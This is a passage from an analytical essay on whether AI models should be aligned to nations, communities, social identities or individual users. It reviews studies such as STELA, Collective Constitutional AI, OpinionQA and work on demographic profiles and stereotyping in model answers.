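On this theory, the nation is only one of many levels of identity. A longer list of fixed communities would not fit the theory either, because people keep changing the boundaries between them.

Zhou and colleagues apply the theory to projects that collect "cultural facts" from the internet, usually in the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". These projects mine discussions of culture, which provide evidence of what people believe about a group rather than how its members behave. For example, they collect online comments that Midwesterners say "pop", not instances of Midwesterners asking for a pop. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the projects therefore collect stereotypes. They miss anything people don't remark on, and they can pick up outdated beliefs. People still describe "authentic"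 Pittsburghers in terms that date from the city's immigrant working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

This argument is theoretical, and Zhou and colleagues did not count how many entries in such a dataset were false. They use "stereotype" as the linguist William Labov did, for a form of speech that people comment on, and such comments can be true. Their argument is a good reason to distrust mined facts as evidence about a culture, but it doesn't show that most of them are wrong. It also applies to smaller units, because a post about what nurses believe is no better evidence than one about what Jordanians believe.

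They advise developers to aim for localization, which in software means adapting a product for a particular audience. The developer first specifies what the product is for and who will use it, then finds out which differences among those users matter. For a health chatbot, how much users know about medicine may matter more than their nationality. A recipe app can usefully suggest substitute ingredients from a user's culture, but a health chatbot that makes similar guesses based on a patient's culture could stigmatise them.

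With localization, the right unit depends on the task, and sometimes it is still the country. For example, an image generator should show the local currency. The approach suits products with a narrow purpose. But the same person may ask a general chatbot about recipes, chemotherapy and divorce, and localization gives its developer no way to decide whose view of divorce to follow.

### Rules from eight focus groups

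In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 44 members of marginalised groups in the United States how a chatbot should behave: 12 women, nine Latinas and Latinos, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group met in two separate sessions.

Experts on abusive speech listed themes that concerned each group. The researchers then had a language model write conversations on those themes between a hostile user and a chatbot. For each session, they chose six to ten conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly toxic. In one, the chatbot tells a user from rural Southeast Asia that they can probably get a doctoral scholarship. When the user mentions having worked for five years as a software engineer, the chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged.

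Participants rated each conversation on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and could explain their ratings. They then discussed the conversations online for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, a remark that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. The researchers merged similar rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said. The final list had 38 rules.

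Bergman and colleagues compared the community rules with those that developers had published for three models, Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing a rule in more than one. Impartiality made up 21% of the entries for the community rules, 4% for Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Harmlessness made up 11% for the community rules and between 30% and 73% for the developers' rules. Only Claude's rules explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence.

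The choice of conversations probably explains part of this contrast. The researchers picked examples of subtle prejudice, so participants talked about fairness and had little reason to bring up human extinction. Differences between the four groups are even less certain. Impartiality made up 24% of the entries for Latinas and Latinos and 20% for Southeast Asians, but those percentages represent only five of 21 entries and six of 30.

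The method was better at producing specific rules that a general survey could easily miss. Latina and Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, and they say it is not yet known whether such rules reduce harm more than developers' rules do.

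### A constitution made by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model in 2023 on principles supplied by members of the public. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, the "constitution", and training then makes such answers more likely.

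The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or unintelligible, which left 275.

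An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 90% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, 73% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.36. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with has less support overall but a higher score, 0.49. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then reworded the selected statements as 75 principles.

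*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly meets the objection, because a large group can't push a statement through against strong opposition from the other group. But it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If both groups support a statement equally, 85% of each must agree (√0.723). The statement could therefore be adopted even if a religious minority that made up 15% of both groups rejected it unanimously.

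The scoring also removed some of the hardest disputes. It excluded the statements that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Researchers often compare countries on such questions, so a constitution made this way settles little on the issues where the choice of unit matters most.

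About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

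On questions from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. If so, a model can behave more as people want even though its answers resemble theirs less. People's views on abortion, for example, may be a poor guide to what they want a chatbot to say about it. A measure such as distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map would wrongly count such a model as less aligned.

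The "public" in this experiment was a sample of people from one country. Huang and colleagues expect that other publics might choose different principles. They did not analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to avoid claiming that the participants "spoke for" those groups.

### People can choose only from what they are offered

Most developers learn people's preferences by showing them several answers from a model and asking which is best. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the answers are often too alike for this to work. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, each with four possible answers. One answer was a model's ordinary reply, one was balanced, and two leaned in opposite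 directions on a dimension of values. To someone struggling with a loss, for instance, one answer might offer the support of faith and another might say that healing takes time.

People's choices varied widely within every country. By contrast, when 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged across models. That share rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values.

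The wider choice of answers also made training more effective. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers to favour particular values, such as traditional ones, beat the original model in only about half of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the results show that a model can learn such preferences, but they don't show that users would be happier with it.

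The same problem can affect focus groups, whose members react to conversations researchers chose. It also limits what anyone can learn by recruiting a wider range of people. A devout widow who joins a study may still be unable to express her preference if every answer she sees is secular.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers can regroup by traits other than country. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants, recruited in the same five countries through a data-labelling company. Despite its name, the dataset does not represent communities in the sense used here. The researchers also tested the models on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, though only to show that ordinary methods fail even on such broad differences. Indian participants in the original survey could answer only in Hindi or English,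 so Tamil speakers could not take part in their own language.

### When a community keeps control

In these three projects, researchers decided what to do with people's answers. Community members had a larger role in Samiksha, a test of health chatbots described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). They supplied data and worked with experts to decide what to judge the chatbots on.

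Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further and built its own speech recognition system for the Māori language. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days to train it. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings and set conditions meant to ensure that Māori benefit from their use. This shows that an Indigenous organisation can run an AI project on its own terms. But transcribing speech doesn't require anyone to decide what Māori think about marriage, so the project is not evidence that a community can agree on values for a model.

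### Do these methods avoid groupism?

The sociologist Rogers Brubaker (2004), in *Ethnicity without Groups*, criticises what he calls groupism, the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as clearly bounded, internally uniform things that act as one. He accepts that ethnicity matters but regards it as a way of seeing the social world. He proposes studying the categories people use, the routines of organisations and other processes that make people think of themselves as a group. When someone says "the Kurds want this", a researcher should ask which party, newspaper or set of respondents said so. People in a conflict have reasons to talk as if their side were united, but Brubaker warns that researchers who talk the same way help make the groups seem more solid than they are.

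The warning applies to communities as much as to nations. The three main projects differ in how they form groups and how they handle disagreement.

| Project | What places people in a group | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues | A trait chosen by the researchers | Comments become rules without a vote |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar votes | Statements that divide the two groups tend to drop out |
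| Zhang and colleagues | Country of recruitment | Each person's choices stay in the data |

Bergman and colleagues are the most open to the charge of groupism. Their participants used two letters instead of their names and shared only the trait they were recruited for, so each session sampled a demographic category rather than bringing together an existing community. "Southeast Asian" can cover a Filipino nurse and a Vietnamese shop owner who have little in common. The two researchers who drew rules from the discussion included any rule that either of them found, so one participant's remark could become a rule from "the community". Bergman and colleagues do acknowledge that the groups are large and varied, and they did not ask participants to reach a consensus.

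Huang and colleagues avoid much of the problem because nobody took part as a representative of a group. They used an algorithm to group participants by their votes. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest finding cultural categories in data instead of fixing them beforehand. However, such algorithms can split people into groups even where opinion shifts gradually. Huang and colleagues' process also produces a single constitution for "the public". Zhang and colleagues preserve the most disagreement, but mainly because they collect individual choices, a method that depends little on the idea of community.

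In their short workshop paper *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu similarly criticize attempts to include "Indigenous communities" as if each had a stable set of preferences. They would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI, such as workers who review disturbing content. This would distinguish a well-paid programmer from a poorly paid content moderator in the same country. But they also list "marginalized language communities" among those at risk, so someone would still have to decide who belongs to those communities.

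### Who belongs, and who speaks?

Zhou and colleagues describe a confrontation between two Latina students at an American high school. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at. The other tells her not to speak Spanish to her, because "your Spanish ain't all that". Both girls would probably give the same ethnicity on a form, but one has questioned how Mexican the other is. A developer who wants a model to follow the values of Mexican Americans can either accept everyone who claims to belong or let some members exclude others. A state can settle a similar dispute by checking a passport, even if the passport shows little about a person's values.

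Most communities do not elect anyone to speak for them. A developer who asks a congregation's elders about divorce may not hear from the women who want one. These women may find it harder to dissent in a small community than in a nation, because everyone knows them and they have fewer allies.

Bergman and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping participants anonymous, recruiting people of different ages and incomes, and having the moderator make sure they took turns. They also accept that some people's preferences are unethical, and that experts may have to overrule a community whose rules conflict with human rights. This would protect some dissenters, but it would also let experts chosen by the company make the final decision.

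### Overlap and cost

A Kurdish nurse in Berlin may belong to a hospital ward, a mosque and a network of relatives in three countries. If these groups disagree about caring for elderly parents, the instruction "follow her community" doesn't specify which one to follow. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly, since just ten communities allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of memberships.

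Modular Pluralism, a design described in *Positive Alignment* (2026), makes it easier to add communities. It connects a general model to a collection of small models, each representing a particular community or perspective, and developers can add another without retraining the general model. They must still decide which small models should influence an answer to the nurse, and what to do when their outputs conflict. Bergman and colleagues found tensions between rules even among their own participants, and expect to encounter groups with incompatible preferences as their method spreads. They suggest going back to the communities, deferring to other people, or both.

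Finding enough skilled staff would probably be a bigger obstacle than paying participants. Bergman and colleagues paid each person $150, or $6,600 in all, which averages $1,650 per group. Paying one group in each of 5,000 communities at that rate would cost about $8.3 million, which a large AI company could afford. But each session also needed a moderator who understood both group discussion and language models, and the project relied on outside experts and on two researchers who analysed every discussion.

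Bergman and colleagues call their method scalable because other researchers can repeat it elsewhere, and *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* makes a similar claim for its own. But Bergman and colleagues leave open how many groups would be enough, and whether developers should adapt models to each place at all. If companies began with the communities that were easiest to recruit, small communities with no trained moderator who spoke their language would probably be heard last.

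## Would social identities be better units than nations?

Large surveys already record each respondent's age, sex and education, and often their religion, income and ethnicity. A developer could use these records to match a model to Catholics, graduates or people over 65 without convening them under trained moderators, who are scarce. A social identity in this sense is a group whose members share a recorded trait, even if they never interact. Such groups divide countries and also cross their borders. A survey that asked about ethnicity could count Kurds in several states together, and one that asked about caste could show how a model treats Indians whose answers are obscured by the national average.

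### Sixty groups of Americans

The proposal goes back to OpinionQA, the dataset behind *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects from abortion to automation, with the answers of 60 groups such as Democrats, Mormons and people earning under $30,000. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with a group's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account:

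alignment = average over questions of [1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)]

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. The breakdown also revealed failures that a national average would have hidden. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. OpenAI had reported that hardly any of the raters who helped tune its models were over 65, which may explain part of the gap.

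The researchers then told the models which group to answer for, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They tried three ways of specifying the group, such as a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and kept the best result for each question. Most models improved, but by about the same amount for every group, so they still represented some groups better than others. The group a model matched most closely also depended on the topic. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave broadly liberal answers, but its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

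A high score on this measure doesn't show that a model has learned a group's opinions. If a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four ordered options, a model that gives every option an equal chance scores 0.83, while one that always picks the group's favourite scores 0.67. This effect may partly explain the actual scores. Ada, an early OpenAI model without tuning on human feedback, scored 0.79 to 0.82 across five ideological groups, while text-davinci-003, which usually put over 99% of its probability on one option, scored 0.66 to 0.72. The researchers warn developers not to treat the dataset as a benchmark to optimise.

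Later work has mostly tested whether a model answers better when the prompt specifies whom it is answering for. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which the effects of demographic prompts varied with the model and the wording, and one from 2025 in which models failed to predict individuals' values from demographic facts. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reports more encouraging results, with simulated people whose answers broadly tracked those of human groups sorted by continent, education and type of residence. But the prompts also described each simulated person's values, such as how religious or trusting they were, so it is unclear how much the group labels contributed.

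### How much ethnicity explains

*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) used survey data from 76 countries and found far more variation within ethnic groups than between them. This counts against the common assumption that ethnic groups pass the test applied to countries and communities, which is that members answer alike and outsiders answer differently. The detailed figures below come from the 2015 working paper of the same name.

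They began with the chance that two randomly chosen people answer a question differently, which gives

share between groups = (chance for two people from the country − average chance for two people from the same group) ÷ chance for two people from the country

Like the intraclass correlation, this share runs from 0 to 1. *Breakdowns of social consensus* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg, 2016) gives the example of two Ethiopian peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo. The share would be 1 if all the Amhara believed that children should be obedient and none of the Oromo did.

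The share averaged 1.2% across the 76 countries. When Desmet and colleagues treated countries as the groups instead, it was 7.4%, about six times as large. Even in India, where ethnic groups differed most, the share was below 7.4%.

A share of 1.2% can still reflect a difference that a newspaper would report. If a country consists of two equally large groups and splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the share is the square of the gap between the groups. A gap of 11 percentage points, with 55.5% of one group and 44.5% of the other saying yes, gives 1.2%. Guessing each person's answer from their group would be right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

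Ethnicity matters more in some regions than in others. After allowing for age, sex, education and income, Desmet and colleagues found statistically significant differences between ethnic groups on 67% of questions in South Asia, 63% in East Asia and 62% in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 31% in Western Europe and 17% in Latin America. The differences were somewhat larger on religion, morals and national identity than on other subjects. Civil wars were also more likely in countries where values and ethnicity overlapped more. A developer in India therefore has more reason than one in Argentina to check a model against the values of different ethnic groups.

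Other identities also explained little of the variation in answers to the same surveys. Age, sex, education and income together explained an average of 2.7% of the variation within a country, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%. If country accounts for 7.4% of the world's variation and these five traits for 4.1% of the rest, all six together account for about 11%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different calculations, and it is probably too low because of random error in single answers. It also leaves out religion and occupation. In the samples that Taras and colleagues compared, occupation explained differences in power distance better than country did.

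### What a profile does to a person's answers

Zhong and colleagues tested whether telling a model about a person's identity helps it answer as that person would. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey's seventh wave and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions first with no information about anyone, and then for each respondent, given a short profile with traits such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. They measured alignment as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's, averaged over the 1,000 people. A model can achieve some correlation without knowing anything about the respondent, because almost everyone rates family as important, for example.

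Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models. The researchers then asked whether the answers had moved toward the person or toward the person's group. They defined a group's centre as its members' median answer to each question, and measured

homogenization rate = share of users for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than the user's own answers are

Suppose a group's centre is 5 on each of two questions and one member answers 2 and 8. Her distance from the centre is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2. If the model answers 4 and 6 for her, its distance is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4. She counts toward the rate because the model's answers are closer to the centre than hers. She would also count if the model answered 6 and 4, even though both answers would be on the opposite side of the centre from hers. Among real people the rate is about 50%, because either of two randomly chosen members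 is equally likely to be closer to the centre.

| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
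| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B had the highest alignment with profiles and the highest homogenization. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model gained more from profiles and homogenized more than the smaller one.

Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the homogenization depended on the groups themselves. For each of six traits, they shuffled the group labels among the respondents 10,000 times, so that "people over 65", say, became a random set of people, and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. If the real labels give a higher rate than 95% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. Five models met this threshold on all six traits, Qwen2.5-7B on three, and Llama-3.1-8B on one.

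The test is good evidence that the models used the group labels, but it doesn't measure how much of the homogenization comes from them. With 1,000 people, the rates for shuffled groups probably vary little, so a rate even slightly above them would be statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 69.4% was well above the human baseline, but for half the traits it was too close to the rates for random groups to rule out chance. Much of that model's pull was probably toward the middle of opinion in general.

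A high rate isn't necessarily a sign of stereotyping either. As with Ziaei's simulated respondents, good guesses vary less than real answers, and a model that guessed as well as a profile allows would have a homogenization rate near 100%. Zhong and colleagues reply that accurate guessing can't explain the pattern, because Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when given profiles and still homogenized. That is a fair point about one small model, but the five models with significant results on every trait all became more accurate.

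Their figures on differences between groups are better evidence of stereotyping. A model that guessed well would keep the groups about as far apart as they really are. Five of the seven models exaggerated the distances, four of them by 40% or more and QwQ-32B by 77%. GPT-5.1, the newest, slightly understated them. Its rate of 80.8% could therefore reflect sensible guesses from limited information, whereas Qwen2.5-72B placed people closer to their groups, and the groups further apart, than they really are.

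### What conversation changed

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation of up to five turns. GPT-5 played each respondent, asking a chatbot for advice on careers or investments and mentioning the facts from the profile. The models then answered the 55 questions for that user. Homogenization fell for all seven models, from an average of 66.2% to 43.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact label leads a model to retrieve the group's typical answers, while the details of a conversation partly override those answers.

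Conversation length affected the models differently. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was still 80.5% after three turns but fell to 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell gradually, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70%.

However, GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the same profile, so a conversation couldn't reveal the respondent's real opinions on religion or work unless the profile already implied them. The answers moved away from the group's without moving closer to the respondent's. For most models, alignment was slightly lower with conversations than with profiles. GPT-5.1's fell from 0.61 to 0.54 after career conversations and 0.57 after investment ones.

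In a further test with 80 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, three of four models gave answers significantly further from the group centres than they had with profiles. This makes it less likely that the effect came from GPT-5's writing, but the test again measured distance from a group, not closeness to the speaker. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3% when profiles included statements drawn from respondents' survey answers. Zhong and colleagues think the statements may have reinforced the group label, and treat the result as preliminary. The result suggests that personal information won't always weaken a stereotype if the label stays in the prompt.

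### Speaking for a group from outside

Sensible guessing is a weaker excuse when researchers ask a model for many answers and expect them to vary as people's do. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models' answers vary this way, using 3,200 participants and 16 American identities, including women, Generation Z, people with impaired vision and Black men. For each identity and question, the study collected 100 free-text answers from people and 100 from each of four models, including GPT-4. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. People's answers were more specific, and one person described using both "he" and "they".

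Raising GPT-4's temperature makes its output more random, but even at a setting of 1.4, when the model produced nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity, the models' answers for White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". A blind voter's view of immigration may have nothing to do with blindness. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to the training text, in which writers seldom state their own identity and often mention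 other people's.

Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though names helped less for White men and women. In tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, the models showed no clear tendency to resemble outsiders. All four models date from 2023, so the size of these effects may have changed. Wang and colleagues expect the faults to persist as long as developers train models to predict the most likely text without information about who wrote it, but they make no claim about other training methods.

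### Seven hundred and twenty kinds of person

Most of these tests describe a group by one trait at a time, but everyone has several. Black women may differ from White women and from Black men, which is why Wang and colleagues included four combinations of race and gender. A developer who wanted to match every combination would soon run out of people to ask. Two genders, five age bands, four levels of education, six religions and three classes give

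2 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 720 combinations

A survey of 1,500 people has about two respondents for each combination of identities. Even if every combination were equally common, about 90 would have no respondents, and more would probably be empty in practice because real populations are much less even. With two respondents, the share who approve of divorce can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Getting 100 people for each combination would take at least 72,000 interviews in every country, and dividing them further into five ethnic groups would raise that to 360,000.

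Statisticians can avoid most of this if the effects of identities simply add up. They then estimate a starting value and an adjustment for each trait:

expected answer = starting value + gender + age + education + religion + class

This takes 16 numbers instead of 720, because one category of each trait serves as the reference and needs no adjustment. A survey of 1,500 people has about 94 respondents for each number. A researcher could estimate the answer of an elderly, working-class Buddhist graduate without having interviewed one.

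Adding the effects of separate traits fails when one trait changes the effect of another. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, secular people rate a practice 5 if they have little education and 7 if they are graduates, while devout people rate it 4 and 2 respectively. Education raises the secular rating and lowers the devout rating by the same amount, so if the four groups are equally large, the additive formula assigns education no effect. It predicts 6 for all secular people and 3 for all devout people, which is off by one point for every group.

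Wightman and colleagues found that in Europe, letting the effects of religion or education differ by country added little. This supports the additive view for combinations with nationality, but it doesn't settle whether, for example, religion changes the effect of gender. Tests of overall fit can also miss a small group. A combination that makes up one person in 200 could differ from the additive prediction by a standard deviation and still account for only about half a percent of the variance.

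A compromise is to mix the additive prediction with each combination's own average, just as a researcher can mix a zone's average with a small survey of one country. Suppose that combinations differ from the prediction with a variance of 2, and people within a combination differ with a variance of 80. The combination's own average then gets a weight of about 5% with two respondents and 71% with 100. The method gives sensible estimates for rare combinations, but mostly by assuming that they follow the general pattern, so it is least accurate for people whose experience departs from that pattern.

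### A smaller container

Even perfect estimates for all 720 combinations would still be averages. Dividing each country by identity explains at least as much of the variation in people's answers as country alone, just as dividing zones into countries explains at least as much as the zones do. But the evidence from Desmet and colleagues suggests that the gain is modest, and a developer who replaced countries with identities would lose the variation that nationality explains.

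Identities are more useful for checking a model than for telling it how to answer. OpinionQA showed that models represented widowed Americans poorly, which a comparison between the United States and Jordan could not have shown. That finding requires only a record of widowed people's answers, but instructing a model to give widows the answers that widows usually give also requires assuming that widowhood determines what each of them thinks. This repeats the mistake of the container model, with averages based on fewer respondents.

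A devout 70-year-old widow who asks a chatbot whether to remarry may have already decided to ignore her church on this point. A profile listing her age, religion and marital status would lead a model to predict that she would follow her church. Adding her class and education would place her in a smaller group, but still wouldn't reveal her decision.

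## Should an AI match the individual user instead?

The third proposed replacement for nations, after communities and social identities, treats values as belonging to individuals and matches a model to what each user says, chooses or writes about themselves. The widow who asks a chatbot about remarrying, for example, could tell it that she disagrees with her church on this point.

### The case for individuals

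Much of the case for matching the individual user is that people differ widely within every country, cultural zone and identity group. Individuals also don't need anyone to speak for them. A Kurdish nurse in Berlin can decide for herself which of her communities matters most when her mother needs care.

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes "individualistic alignment", which would infer a person's values from evidence about that person, without first sorting people into categories. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by traits they never chose, such as their country of birth. This matters most for people who have broken with the group they were born into, such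 as a Jordanian atheist.

These arguments are about whose values should count. A model also has to find out what those values are, and researchers have tested how well models do this.

### Predicting one person's answers

Jiang and colleagues built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey. They turned the answers of 93,279 respondents to 253 questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", with an average of 242 per person. They set aside 800 people for testing. For each one, they gave a model up to 200 of the person's statements and had it pick the person's answers to 39 other questions. The easier version of the test offered only broad positions, such as feeling secure or insecure, while the harder version kept finer grades.

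| Method | Information about the person | Correct, easier version | Correct, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | None | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | Demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | None | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 200 of the person's answers | 73.7% | 59.5% |
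| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 200 of the person's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Even with 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o did worse at predicting their other answers than a rule that gives everyone the world's most common answer. A simple statistical method did much better with the same 200 answers, so the problem was the model rather than a lack of information. The method searched the whole survey for the respondents whose answers best matched the person's, then took a majority vote among them. It doesn't consider nationality, though many of the most similar respondents may be from the person's own country.

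Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of information. A model trained on demographic facts, and given only those in the test, was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 73.5% for one trained on people's own answers and given those. This is a fairer comparison than the one with GPT-4o, because each model was trained to use the kind of information it received. The model using personal answers beat the worldwide majority vote by more than eight percentage points, and the one using demographic facts beat it by about two.

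The statements a model was given and the ones it had to predict came from the same questionnaire, which makes the task easier. Someone who says that God is very important in her life will probably also say that she prays. A model that predicts the second answer from the first may still fail to predict what she wants from a chatbot when she asks about her son's divorce.

### Results with newer models

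*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used data from a panel of Dutch households that are surveyed repeatedly, sampling 500 people for each task. In one task, the models had to predict people's answers to the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires, on subjects such as health, religion and politics, from their answers to earlier, one-off surveys that often covered other topics. Everyone in the study lived in the Netherlands, so knowing their country could not help the models tell them apart.

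With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 47.8% of the time. With 34 background facts, such as age, income and household type, it reached 50.7%. A summary of the person's earlier answers, plus those most relevant to each question, raised this to 53.1%. The other two models made similar gains from the earlier answers.

The same information improved the overall spread of answers much more. GPT-5.4's divergence from the real distributions, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.53 to 0.31. Personal histories made the simulated population more like the real Dutch population without making the model much better at predicting what a particular Dutch person thinks. The models did worst on people with unusual combinations of answers, who are also the people a national average is likely to serve badly.

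*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from using people's own survey answers. It used a European survey of older people to simulate their attitudes to personal finance. Simulated people built only from demographic facts gave answers too close to the population average, and too rarely gave a wrong answer or said "don't know". Only those built from a larger set of survey answers reproduced how the three attitudes under study affected one another.

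### A profile the user can read

A list of 200 survey answers is hard to check. Sorensen and colleagues tested a shorter substitute called a value profile, which describes in ordinary language what a person seems to care about. One model reads some of the person's past ratings and writes the profile. A second model, trained for this task, uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

They measured how much each kind of information helped the second model:

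usable information = average surprise without the information − average surprise with it

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. If that probability was 0.5 without a profile and 0.6 with one, the profile supplied log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.26 bits.

The study covered six datasets, four of them large, on subjects such as political opinion, hate speech and toxic language. A person's own past ratings were the most informative. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of that information in all four large datasets. Demographic facts generally added little, except on questions about American politics. They were more useful than profiles there because they included political affiliation. But people choose their political affiliation, so it is arguably closer to a statement of values than to a trait like age.

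Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort people into groups. For ratings of toxic language, sorting people into two like-minded groups predicted the ratings better than sorting them by country. When the researchers made four groups, each had a similar mix of demographic backgrounds. For American political opinion, however, the groups largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives. A familiar group can therefore sometimes summarise people's disagreements well, even if it is individuals who hold values.

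The practical advantage of a profile over a national average is that the user can correct it. Someone who finds "high tolerance for offensive language" in her profile can delete it. She may need to, because the profile is guessed from her ratings, and different values can lead to the same ratings. A profile is also sensitive, particularly for a dissenter whose government might obtain it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles instead, and so choose what to reveal.

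### What people chose in conversation

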